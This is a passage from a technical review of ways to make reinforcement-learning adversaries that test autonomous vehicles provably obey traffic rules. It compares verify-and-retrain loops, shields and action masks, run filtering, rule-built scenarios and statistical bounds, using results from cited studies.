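- One needed no changes. It did break the rule in about 4 per cent of runs from a wider set of starting points, which the proof doesn't cover.
- One broke the rule in 24 per cent of runs from the certified starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total, and the average reward stayed about the same.

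These systems have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues wrote separate code for each system's motion. They call scaling to larger systems the most important challenge for future work.

### Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples

*VESPA* (November 2026) gives some evidence that a verifier's counterexamples are useful for training, which ReachECO can't show because it avoids retraining. VESPA's policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the speed above 28?". When a reachable set breaks the rule, VESPA extracts a region of counterexamples from it and fine-tunes the tree from that region.

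VESPA completed the proof in 53 of 60 runs on a task called MC-C. On a harder task, CP, it proved as many steps safe after two rounds as a baseline called "Uninformed" did after ten. It never proved a CP policy safe for the full length of a run. The obstacle was the memory needed for verification, not the retraining. In these experiments, a tree's average reward also didn't indicate whether it was safe, so engineers can't take a high reward as a sign that the loop is nearly finished.

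*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* is closer in design to what Qin and colleagues had in mind. It trains an ordinary neural controller by reinforcement learning, then trains it further together with a certificate until Marabou finds no more states that violate the certificate's conditions. The controller and its certificate are then both correct for the model.

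The safety-critic method has even less evidence. Boetius and Leue (2024) left experiments to future work. They also assume that the current state and the chosen action fully determine the next state. For an adversary, this holds only if the model includes the software of the vehicle under test.

Putting a verifier inside the training process is an older idea. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), trains a network that receives only the cell a state belongs to. A model checker then tests the rules by searching all possible sequences of cells. If a rule fails in some cell, Trainify splits the cell along the variables that the rule mentions and trains again. In the lead car's Q-table, for example, splitting the top speed band finely enough would let the car accelerate at 29.6 m/s but not at 29.8 m/s.

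Jin and colleagues chose this approach because they saw no evidence at the time that repeated training and verification made policies more reliable. They argued that adjusting a network's weights can have unpredictable effects on whether it obeys the rules. They tested Trainify on 16 combinations of a network and a rule, across six standard control problems, and proved the rule in all 16. For conventionally trained networks, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved the rule in only eight. But six of the other eight used rules that Verisig doesn't support, so the difference is partly due to the verifier. In simulation, the conventionally trained networks broke the rule in three of the 16 combinations, and Trainify's networks broke it in none.

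Trainify splits a cell without checking whether the counterexample is real, which can add rounds of training. Each round of verification took from about one second to 54 minutes, with the longest times for the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

### Ships trained on scenarios in which they broke the rules

If no verifier can handle a system, engineers can still train on the counterexamples a falsifier finds. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) did this for a ship that must follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. They wrote three of the rules in Signal Temporal Logic. When the ship has to give way, each rule requires it to change course visibly within a set time and to resolve the risk of collision.

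In each round of training, a search program looked for movements of a second ship that would make the learning ship break a rule. The resulting scenarios went into a pool of 1,024, from which the learner drew its training episodes. Müller and colleagues tried three search programs and compared them with training on random scenarios:

| Test | Random training | Training with a falsifier |
|---|---|---|
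| Random scenarios: ship reached its goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Random scenarios: a rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Random scenarios: ship obeyed when a rule applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Scenarios from the falsifiers: ship obeyed when a rule applied | 36% | 72–73% |

Training with the falsifiers clearly improved obedience, but the ships still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the difficult scenarios. Those scenarios came from the pools used in the falsifier-based training, which gave the ships trained that way an advantage. The random scenarios are a fairer test because they resemble what the other ships had trained on. Müller and colleagues had also tuned the training settings for random training and used the same settings for the other methods.

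How obedience is counted matters for adversaries too, because an adversary that never approaches a traffic light would have a perfect record on red lights. Similarly, a ship that never meets another at close range can't break a rule about giving way. If such cases count as obedient, the rates on random scenarios are almost equal, at 96 per cent for random training and 96 to 97 per cent with a falsifier. The difference appears only when the count is limited to encounters in which a rule applied.

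### What each loop guarantees

| Loop | How it finds violations | What holds if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO (Kresse and colleagues) | Reachability analysis | Proof for the model, with changes only in repaired cells |
| BBReach or NCubeV with fine-tuning | Verifier | Proof for the model |
| *VESPA* | Reachability analysis | Proof for the model, up to the number of steps checked |
| Controller and certificate trained together | Marabou | Proof for the model |
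| Trainify (Jin and colleagues) | Model checker | Proof for the model |
| Safety critic (Boetius and Leue) | Verifier or falsifier | Proof only with a verifier |
| STLGym | Test runs | No proof |
| Ship training (Müller and colleagues) | Falsifier | No proof, but fewer violations |

ReachECO is also guaranteed to end, unlike the fine-tuning loops.

### What carries over to an adversary

A verifier needs a policy, a model and a rule, and works the same way whatever the policy is for. Some adversaries may be easier to repair than these controllers. Qin and colleagues' Q-table already assigns one action to each of finitely many cells, as ReachECO requires. With three accelerations instead of 11, an 11-step search has to consider about 177,000 sequences instead of 285 billion. The speed rule doesn't need a deep search, because a car within the limits can always obey by holding its speed.

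Rules that involve the vehicle under test would be harder to verify. In the cruise-control experiment, the other car never changed its speed. But an adversary that has to stay ahead during a merge must do so whatever the car behind it does, within the assumed limits. ReachECO could include these possibilities in its sets of next states, but the sets would grow faster and cause more false alarms. Kresse and colleagues didn't test such a case.

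The cruise control also had one action that was always safest, and for the spacecraft, Kresse and colleagues supplied a backup controller that proposed safe actions. At a yellow light, braking is right in some states and accelerating in others, so the search would have to try both. An adversary about to merge can usually stay lawful by keeping to its lane, but it then gives up the attack.

The rise in the cruise control's reward is the result least likely to carry over to adversarial agents. The controller's training already penalised crashes, so removing them helped it do its job. An adversary earns its reward by bringing another car close to failure, and its best attacks may lie right at the edge of what the rules allow, where most repairs take place, so repair could lower its reward. Training the ships to obey more often had a similar effect, cutting the share that reached their goal from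 75 per cent to less than half.

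## Does an agent that obeys its rules still find faults?

A repaired adversary has to obey its rules and still make the vehicle under test fail, whereas a repaired cruise control only has to be safe. A lead car that always drives at 20 m/s obeys its speed limits, and a solver can prove this at once, but the car reveals nothing about the vehicle behind it. A verify-and-repair loop can end with such an agent, because it stops when the verifier finds no counterexample, whether or not the agent still causes failures.

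Qin and colleagues write the two requirements as an intersection of two sets of policies:

`find π in Π(φ) ∩ Π(¬ψ)`

Policies in the first set guarantee that the adversary keeps its rules φ, and policies in the second guarantee that the vehicle under test breaks its specification ψ. Taken literally, the second guarantee requires a failure in every run. Even their grid-world agent does not meet that requirement, since it caught its target from 68 per cent of start states. For testing, the adversary only needs to obey its rules in every run and cause a failure from some start states.

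### When no lawful failure exists

Even this weaker requirement may be impossible to meet. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s with 15 metres between them, and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² once it reacts. The lead car either brakes almost to a standstill or holds its speed:

| Follower reacts after | Lead car | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Crash |
| 1 s | Brakes at 4 m/s² | 9 m |
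| 1 s | Holds its speed | 15 m |
| 0.2 s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 11 m |

A reaction time of one second is a fault at this distance, and hard braking exposes it. If the rules limit the adversary's braking to 4 m/s², braking no longer causes a crash. An adversary that never brakes misses the fault too. In the last row there is no crash because the follower reacts quickly enough. An engineer who knows only that no crash occurred can't tell whether the vehicle is sound, the adversary is passive or a rule is too strict.

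For short runs and simple vehicles, a solver could determine whether any lawful adversary can cause a failure. The engineer would unroll the run as before, but leave the adversary's actions free instead of computing them with its policy, and add the equations of the vehicle under test. The solver then searches for a run that satisfies φ and violates ψ. A "sat" result gives a lawful failure that the trained adversary may have missed. An "unsat" result proves that, in the model, no lawful adversary can cause a failure from these start states in that number of steps.

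For a sound vehicle, "unsat" is the right answer, and good rules make it possible. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, count a collision as valid only if the adversary didn't cut in or brake too close to the vehicle under test, and didn't accelerate into it from behind. With their settings, the safe distance behind a lead car is:

`d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2·v_f + 5`

Here v_f is the follower's speed and v_l the lead car's, in metres per second. If the follower drives at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres when the lead car also drives at 25 m/s and 32.5 metres when it drives at 20 m/s. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that the follower reacts within 0.2 seconds. A follower that reacts this quickly and brakes this hard won't hit a lead car that starts braking at the safe distance or further away, as long as the lead car brakes no harder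 than 5 m/s². Such an attack can therefore succeed only against a vehicle that reacts too late or brakes too gently.

### A weak adversary can make a vehicle look safe

Humeniuk and colleagues gave their adversary its final bonus only for valid failures. On two learned driving controllers, it found more of them than the adversary of Doreste and colleagues, which gets a reward for any crash. But it still missed many. With the same controllers, validity rules and total budget, Humeniuk and colleagues found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures when they spent part of the budget searching for new start conditions and replaying the adversary's successful actions from them.

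The platoon experiment by Chang and colleagues shows a larger difference. The same group of cars seems to fail in about 10 per cent of tests with the learned adversary and about 53 per cent with cross-entropy search. On the multi-lane highway, the learned adversary found more failures, and its crashes scored higher on a measure of risk. However, each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy search, so cross-entropy search found more failures per hour.

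Wang and colleagues reran their scene generator after a failed attack, giving it the path that the vehicle under test had taken to escape. Against one reactive controller, the first attempt succeeded in 39 per cent of scenes. Up to five more rounds raised the rate to 53 per cent, with the same controller and the same constraints on the attackers. In about one scene in seven, the controller had looked safe only because the first attack was poorly timed or aimed.

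### An acceptance test for a repaired adversary

Testers should therefore prove that a repaired adversary obeys its rules, and also compare how often the vehicle under test fails against the original and repaired versions from the same start states.

The comparison should count only failures in which the adversary obeyed its rules, because the others are not informative. Suppose the vehicle under test fails from 550 of 1,000 start states before the adversary is repaired and from 330 afterwards, a fall of 40 per cent. If a monitor finds that the adversary broke a rule in 200 of the first 550 failures and in none of the later 330, the number of informative failures has fallen by only 20, from 350 to 330.

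If the repaired adversary causes no failures, engineers can plant a known fault in the vehicle under test, such as the one-second reaction time in the example. If the adversary misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Engineers can then try a different search method under the same rules. If that method finds the planted fault, the adversary is too weak; otherwise, the rules may be too strict.

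*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) also separately measures how often the adversary achieves its own objective and how often the vehicle under test fails to yield or reduce the risk in a conflict over right of way. If the first rate is high and the second low, the vehicle has probably coped with real challenges, but if both are low, the test has shown little.

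The success rates that Qin and colleagues report cover only part of this:

| Case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grid world, trained agent | 68% of start states |
| Grid world, random agents | About 10% of start states |
| Lead car, deep Q-network | 54.8% |
| Lead car, Q-table | 55.8% |
| Lane change | 71% to 76% of episodes |
| Yellow light | 60% to 64% of episodes |

The comparison with random agents shows that the grid task isn't trivial. But none of these figures measures verified obedience, so they can't be used as the "before" figures in a before-and-after comparison without a new count of the runs in which the agents obeyed their rules.

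### What obedience costs

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an adversary with a proof of obedience. The closest evidence comes from generators of dangerous traffic scenes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, built one called SAGE, whose aggressiveness users can adjust without retraining. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that generates vehicle paths, one mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to drive realistically. SAGE then mixes the weights of the two networks:

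`θ = (1 − λ)·θ_realistic + λ·θ_adversarial`

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the paths more aggressive. Nie and colleagues compared three settings with older methods, including CAT, which searches a set of candidate paths for one that causes a collision:

| Generator | Success against a replayed car | Success against a learned driver | Realism penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, mildest | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
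| SAGE, middle | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| Hand-written attack | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |

The penalties come from the tests against the replayed car, and lower is better. From the mildest to the most aggressive setting, SAGE's success against that car rose almost fivefold. The driving also became much less natural, and the realism penalty more than quadrupled. But it became hardly less lawful, at least as measured by the line-crossing penalty, which rose by only 14 per cent.

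One likely reason is that Nie and colleagues' training ranks any path that complies with the map above any path that doesn't, however strong the attack. When they removed this requirement, compliance collapsed because the model learned to take shortcuts off the road. Even with the requirement, slightly more than 10 per cent of paths broke the map rules, so this kind of training doesn't replace a proof. Proofs for the two original networks wouldn't cover their mixtures, because mixing the weights of two networks that comply with the rules can produce one that doesn't, so engineers would have to verify every setting they use.

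Wang and colleagues followed the same evaluation protocol and did better on both measures. Their generator succeeded against 92.6 per cent of replayed cars and 39 per cent of learned drivers, with a line-crossing penalty of zero. They also required that only one chosen attacker hit the vehicle under test. A version that could use as many attackers, but had no trained model to choose them, succeeded in 93 per cent of scenes, but several vehicles collided in 43.6 per cent. The full system avoided these pile-ups, and its success rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower. A rule seems to reduce attack success only slightly if the generator can find another attack that obeys it.

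Success against a replayed car is a poor measure of fault-finding, though. That car repeats a recorded drive and can't brake, so hitting it exposes no fault in its decisions. A test adversary needs to be measured against a driver that can react, and every method in the table did worse against one. These generators also choose whole paths, so their small losses may not carry over to a policy that decides again at every step.

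### Reusing the adversary on a changed vehicle

Engineers would like to reuse a repaired adversary when the software of the vehicle under test changes. In the grid world, Qin and colleagues trained their agent against a target that moves two cells per step. Without retraining, the agent caught the target from 68 per cent of start states when the target moved one cell per step, and from 72.5 per cent when it moved three or four.

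*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019; title from the 2021 version) proves a theorem about such changes. It compares two systems, each consisting of the adversary and one version of the vehicle under test. The systems are ε-approximately bisimilar if one can pair their states so that paired states differ by at most ε, and the next states also form a pair whenever the adversary takes the same action in both. The theorem states that if the adversary has made the old version fail with robustness τ, and ε is smaller than τ, then the new version fails too and the adversary still obeys its rules.

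In the lead-car case, the vehicle under test fails if the gap drops below 4.7 metres. Suppose the old version let it drop to 4.2 metres, so τ is 0.5. If the new version's gap always stays within 0.3 metres of the old one, the new gap drops to 4.5 metres or less, and the vehicle still fails. If the two can differ by 0.6 metres, the new gap might drop only to 4.8 metres, and the vehicle would pass.

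This argument works if the adversary repeats its recorded actions. But a learned adversary chooses its actions from what it observes, and the new version leads it into slightly different states. A small difference can make it accelerate instead of brake, and the two runs may then diverge widely. The proof doesn't rule this out, so it gives stronger support for replaying a fixed script than for reusing a reactive agent.

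The claim about the rules also requires ε to be smaller than the margin by which each rule held in the old run. If the adversary came within 0.1 m/s of its speed limit in the old run, a difference of 0.3 m/s could put it over the limit in the new one. The theorem requires the two systems to agree closely on the quantities in the vehicle's specification, but not on those in the adversary's rules.

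The theorem also cannot apply to an update that fixes the fault, because if the same actions no longer cause a failure, the two runs must differ by at least τ. It is therefore useful mainly for small updates that leave the fault in place.

To test the idea, Qin and colleagues divided the cells of a ten-by-ten grid into smaller ones. The target used the finer grid, while the adversary kept acting as if it were on the coarse one. The adversary caught the target from 89 per cent of start states with ε = 3 and from 78 per cent with ε = 5. These are good results for an agent without retraining, but the theorem guarantees 100 per cent wherever its conditions hold.

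The 2023 version also tests reuse from new start states, with the same vehicle under test. Qin and colleagues took a lead-car start that had led to a failure and sampled others with similar learned values. Their theorem for approximate values gives a minimum robustness for the failure from each new start:

| Largest difference in value | Minimum robustness by the theorem | New start states | Vehicle under test failed |
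|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
| 0.2 | −0.09 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
| 1 | −1.07 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.29 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

The number of failures stopped growing at 1,565, apparently because widening the range beyond 0.2 added only start states from which the vehicle stayed safe. So the learned values were a good guide to where the adversary could cause a failure.

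However, the first row conflicts with the theorem. A positive minimum means the vehicle should have failed from all 1,225 start states, but it stayed safe from 33 of them. Qin and colleagues compare the minimum only with the average robustness, which is higher. The learned values were probably less accurate than the calculation requires.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether their adversary could be reused on different driving software. They judged each collision by whether a model of a careful and competent driver, taken from a UN regulation, would have avoided it. The model would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions with the original planner, and 87.8 and 86.0 per cent with two other planners, without retraining the adversary. The share fell further on new roads, to 76.4 per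 cent on Chinese highways and 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts. These are shares of the collisions that occurred, so they don't show whether the adversary caused fewer collisions.

Proofs of obedience carry over on different grounds, because they depend on what each proof assumed about the vehicle under test:

| What the proof covers | After a change to the vehicle under test |
|---|---|
| Speed limit, with any behaviour by the other car | Still valid |
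| Red light, with any behaviour by the other car and a fixed light schedule | Still valid if the schedule is the same |
| Staying ahead in a merge, if the other car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² | Still valid if the new vehicle respects that limit |
| Any rule, with the other car's software in the formula | Needs a new proof |

The first two proofs still hold because they already cover anything the other car might do. They don't show that the adversary still causes failures, so engineers have to measure the failure rate again for each new version. If the rate has dropped and they retrain the adversary, they also have to verify every rule again.

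## Can the rules be enforced without proving anything about the network?

A proof about a policy covers only one network, so engineers who retrain the adversary have to verify it again. They can avoid this by putting a small program, called a shield, between the network and the car to block every forbidden action. The adversary then obeys its rules whatever its network computes. Other methods check finished runs, build scenarios directly from the rules so that they comply, or estimate from samples how often the adversary breaks the rules.

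### Shields and action masks

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common kinds of shield. If the agent chooses among a few fixed actions, the shield can be a mask that removes the forbidden ones. If the agent outputs a number, such as an acceleration, the shield can replace a forbidden value with a permitted one.

For the lead car, which must stay between 0.1 and 30 m/s, the mask needs only two lines:

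```
above 29.7 m/s: don't accelerate
below 0.4 m/s:  don't brake
```

With this mask, the original network holds its speed when moving at 29.8 m/s and accelerates when moving at 0.3 m/s in front of a close follower. The repaired network makes the same choices, but masking doesn't require finding the faulty states or changing any weights.

This still requires proving that every action left on the list keeps the car within its limits, but the proof is very short and doesn't involve the network. The network can therefore be any size, and can even drive from camera images, as long as the simulator gives the shield the true speed. The proof does depend on the model of the car. If a step can add 0.1 m/s more than the model predicts, the mask must forbid accelerating when the car is already above 29.6 m/s and holding speed when it is above 29.9 m/s.

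### Rules that need look-ahead

A mask that checks only the next second isn't enough for the red-light rule. In the yellow-light example, it would let the car hold its speed at the start, after which no lawful action is left. A working shield has to forbid every action that leads into the losing set:

| Situation | Time to red | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m from the line at 18 m/s | 2 s | Brake, accelerate |
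| 15 m from the line at 12 m/s, after braking | 1 s | Brake |
| 10.5 m from the line at 21 m/s, after accelerating | 1 s | Hold, accelerate |

In the last row, braking would leave the car in the intersection on red, so a shield that always falls back on braking would break the rule. *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) uses this fallback for a group of learned cars around the vehicle under test. If a car's next manoeuvre would bring it too close to another vehicle or take it off the road, the car brakes instead. The check doesn't look ahead, so a fast car may start braking too late. The system still found up to 136 per cent more failures than the best earlier technique, which suggests that an adversary can still find failures under such simple constraints.

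Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute the look-ahead. Their tool takes a model with finitely many states and assigns a risk to each action a in each state s:

`risk(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · p(s')`

Here P(s' | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s', and p(s') is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s'. At the start of the yellow-light example, holding speed has a risk of 1, while braking and accelerating have a risk of 0. The shield allows every action whose risk doesn't exceed a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones, so a run that starts in the losing set has no guarantee.

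For a rule that must always hold, the threshold should be zero. Pranger and Könighofer's example code uses 5 per cent, but this limit applies to each decision, so the risks can add up over a run. The same code looks 15 steps ahead, which is 1.5 seconds at ten decisions per second, but a car braking from 18 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3 seconds to stop.

The tool can also treat other agents as opponents that always do what is worst for the shielded agent. An adversary that has to stay ahead of the vehicle under test during a merge needs this version, with that vehicle as the opponent. The faster the model allows the vehicle to accelerate, the fewer actions the shield leaves the adversary. Because shields restrict agents in this way, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares them by the share of actions they still allow as well as by their safety.

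If the probabilities in the model are unknown, engineers can estimate them from simulated steps. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range of probabilities for each step, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. A shield that uses only the most likely estimate has no guarantee and can allow unsafe behaviour.

### Why Qin and colleagues preferred training

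In the 2020 version of their paper, Qin and colleagues write that work on safe reinforcement learning typically takes this approach, running a model checker at each time step and letting the agent choose only among the actions that preserve the rules. Their own agent instead explores and learns to respect the rules "naturally". They don't explain why this is better, and the likely reasons are weak.

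Computing time is one possible reason, but the delay might hardly matter. Pranger and Könighofer's tool calculates all the risks once, before training, and the shield then just looks them up. Even if a shield made each decision take 40 times as long, a network that takes a millisecond per decision would need only about 0.8 seconds more over 20 decisions. By comparison, Qin and colleagues' lead-car runs took 29 seconds on average with a neural network and 83 seconds with a Q-table.

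Masking probably helps an adversary learn faster, because an unrestricted adversary spends many of its training runs on attacks that don't count because they break the rules. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that masking consistently sped up learning in driving and robotics, though those agents were not adversaries. A shielded adversary also obeys its rules while it is still exploring, which an agent trained only by rewards can't do.

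The learning algorithm has to take the shield into account. In Q-learning, each update must use the best permitted next action. If the shield replaces an action after the agent has chosen it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises basing the value estimates on the action the car carried out. Adding a shield only after training may ruin the attack. For example, if the adversary has learned to cause crashes by reversing, a shield that forbids reversing blocks its only method.

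Shields and the SMT check both need a model of the car, so the effort of building one doesn't favor either method. An advantage of verifying and retraining is that the finished agent works without an extra program in any simulator that matches the model, while a shield has to run alongside the agent in every test.

### Finding out where the shield is needed

If a shield is slow, a verifier can find the states in which it isn't needed. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in five steps:

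1. A fast sampling method divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. Marabou, the neural-network verifier, checks the probably safe regions and reclassifies any in which it finds a violation.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in one task, so that the agent can quickly check whether it is in one.
4. A solver can simplify the description of these regions further, although this made the check slightly slower in the experiments, and Corsi and colleagues left it out.
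5. The shield runs only in the unsafe regions.

Merging may add some safe states to the unsafe regions. The shield then runs more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on five agents in each of two navigation tasks. The table compares the computing time with that of the same agent without a shield:

| Task | Shield always on | Shield on only where needed | Share of decisions checked |
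|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% |

In Particle World, the permanent shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of decisions, so it was unnecessary for most of them. Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent to find the safe regions on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for Mapless Navigation to save time, so those agents have only a probabilistic guarantee.

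The map of safe regions applies to only one network, so engineers have to recompute it after retraining. The method is therefore most useful for a finished adversary whose shield takes a lot of computation, like the one in these experiments, which encoded 1,000 formulas. The lead car's mask consists of two comparisons, so the method would save almost no computation there.

### Discarding unlawful runs

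Engineers can also let the adversary drive without restrictions and keep only the runs in which it obeyed every rule. This requires only a monitor, and it works for any adversary, including one whose software nobody can inspect.

Filtering takes more simulation time the less often the adversary follows the rules. If one run in ten is lawful and each run takes 29 seconds, getting a lawful run takes almost five minutes of simulation on average. The simulator can save some of this time by stopping a run as soon as the adversary breaks an "always" rule. But filtering doesn't train the adversary to follow the rules, so if all its attacks depend on reversing, no failures remain after filtering.

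Generators that choose among whole paths, like that of Wang and colleagues, can immediately try another candidate when a path breaks a rule, so filtering is often enough for them. A policy that decides at every step can't swap one finished path for another, so each rejection requires a new run.

### Scenarios built from rules

Instead of rejecting unlawful scenarios afterwards, a generator can use the rules to construct them. Zeng and colleagues (November 2026) write each scenario as a set of STL clauses and assign every clause to one road user, who alone may change its path to satisfy it. These are the main duties when a lead vehicle brakes suddenly:

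| Road user | Duty |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle | Brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, so that the vehicle under test would hit it without reacting |
| Lead vehicle | Stay in the lane and on the road, and clear of other traffic |
| Vehicle under test | From 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable, stay behind the lead vehicle without touching it |

The generator starts with a recorded or simulated scene and searches for the smallest change that satisfies the clauses. It first changes the attacker's path while the vehicle under test drives on without reacting. Then it keeps the attacker's path fixed and searches for a response by the vehicle under test that avoids the crash. A monitor checks the result against the same clauses.

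With the duties assigned, 71 per cent of the scenarios from 400 attempts passed independent checks. When each clause could instead change the path of every vehicle it mentioned, only 1 per cent were valid, because the easiest way to protect the vehicle under test was to move the attacker out of its way. Changing both paths together, rather than in order, lowered the rate only to 66 per cent. But in 41 per cent of the cut-ins generated this way, the attacker would have hit the vehicle under test if that vehicle had not reacted, although the specification asked only for an unsafe gap.

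The monitor accepted 204 scenarios, and 203 of them passed the independent checks. It also rejected 81 scenarios that passed those checks, so its strictness rules out some usable tests. Language models can draft the specifications, and a program checks each draft for errors, such as a clause that lets the vehicle under test react before the attack is noticeable. With drafts from one model, the generator produced valid scenarios for 11 of 16 crash types.

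Because the generator makes the smallest sufficient change, its attacks are mild unless the specification requires more severe ones. In half of the valid braking scenarios built from recorded scenes in the nuScenes dataset, braking at 0.5 m/s² was enough to avoid the crash. Adding a clause that requires a more dangerous situation raised that deceleration to 2 m/s². On the cases that remained valid, the failure rate of one learned planner, Flow Planner, rose from 13 to 42 per cent.

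When Zeng and colleagues test other planners, the attacker follows a fixed path, so its obedience is easy to establish. One check is enough, because a path that keeps to the speed limit does so whichever vehicle is being tested. But the attack can't adapt to that vehicle, and Qin and colleagues trained an agent so that it could. Zeng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Computing the test agent

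If the situation is simple enough, a program can compute the test agent's behaviour from the requirements, so there is no learned policy to verify. For fixed paths, Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier method that represents a scenario as a sequence of scenes, such as one car driving behind another and then beside it. It calculates the paths of all vehicles with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the problem has no solution, no scenario meets the specification. A later method uses reachability analysis to avoid the whole-number variables and also accepts nonlinear traffic rules.

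A test agent that reacts to the system under test needs a strategy rather than a fixed path. *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements* (Sankur, Jéron and colleagues) treats a test as a game in which the tester chooses inputs and the system responds with outputs. A winning strategy reaches the test's goal whatever the system outputs. If no such strategy exists, the tester aims for a "cooperative" state, from which at least one possible output brings the goal closer. This works only if the system produces such an output.

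Sankur and colleagues use these strategies to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. After enough visits to a state, the search considers every input there, so it can find goals that the strategies would miss. In a small case study, the combined method reached a goal that neither the search nor the strategies reached alone.

A winning strategy for causing a crash would be useless to a test adversary, because it would prove that the vehicle under test could not have prevented the crash however it reacted. A better goal is a demanding situation that the vehicle can still escape.

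A method developed at Caltech computes test agents of this kind. In one test, a walking robot has to reach a goal on a grid, and a second robot, the test agent, has to make it pass through certain cells on the way. Mixed-integer programming first chooses which of the walking robot's moves to block, always leaving a route to the goal open. A game solver then looks for a strategy that lets the second robot block those moves by standing in the right cells at the right times, without causing collisions or blocking the way forever.

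Sometimes no such strategy exists, for example because the second robot can't get from one cell to the next in time. The program then excludes this choice of blocked moves and computes another. The rejected plan works like a counterexample in verify-and-retrain, except that the program corrects a plan instead of a network. In one maze, the program rejected four plans before finding one the robot could carry out.

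The finished test agent obeys its rules in the model by construction. A route to the goal is always open, so a robot that fails the test has made a mistake. But the method needs a finite model of where the system under test can go, and the computation grows quickly. On grids of 20 by 20 cells with the most complicated requirements, the optimisation found no plan within ten minutes. Traffic with continuous speeds and distances would need a coarse grid or a very large one.

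### Estimating how often the adversary breaks its rules

If engineers have no usable model, they can run the finished adversary many times and count its violations. Suppose it breaks a rule in a fraction p of runs. The probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that p is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent:

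`0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995`

About 3,000 runs without a violation are therefore enough. If they took as long on average as Qin and colleagues' lead-car runs, they would take 24 hours for the neural network and 69 hours for the Q-table. A limit of 0.01 per cent would require ten times as many runs.

A smaller sample can give a false sense of safety. Corsi and colleagues' five Particle World agents each completed 100 random trials without a collision, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In another experiment without a shield, the same agents had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If these are shares of runs, each agent had a 54 to 81 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

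Even 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about start states or vehicles outside the sample, so the count has to restart when the vehicle under test gets new software. The bound also allows rare faults. The lead-car network that speeds in one state in 16,600 would pass a test of 2,995 random states about 83 per cent of the time.

The overall rate of rule-breaking can also be low while the rate among failures is high. Suppose the vehicle under test fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, and the adversary breaks a rule in just under 0.1 per cent, always while causing a failure. Almost a fifth of the failures then involve a broken rule. Engineers should therefore run a monitor on every failure as well.

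Repeated retraining weakens the statistical evidence further. Each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing an adversary that breaks its rules in at least 0.1 per cent of runs. If engineers retrain and test up to ten times until an adversary passes, the chance of accepting a bad one can reach 40 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require about 5,300 clean runs per test instead of 3,000.

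### How the methods compare

For the lead car's speed rule, the mask is clearly the easiest choice. The other methods are better suited to different rules and kinds of test:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify and retrain | The network obeys in every situation the model covers | A model of the car and a network small enough to verify | Repeated proofs, and the loop may not end | The agent must work without extra software |
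| Shield or mask | Every action obeys, whatever the network computes | A model of the car, plus the losing set for some rules | An extra program in every run | The rules are simple, or the network is large or changes often |
| Verification-guided shield | The same as a shield | A shield and a verifiable network | Hours of verification for each network | The shield is slow and the network is finished |
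| Filtering | Every run that remains is lawful | A monitor | Wasted runs | Tests run in simulation and violations are rare |
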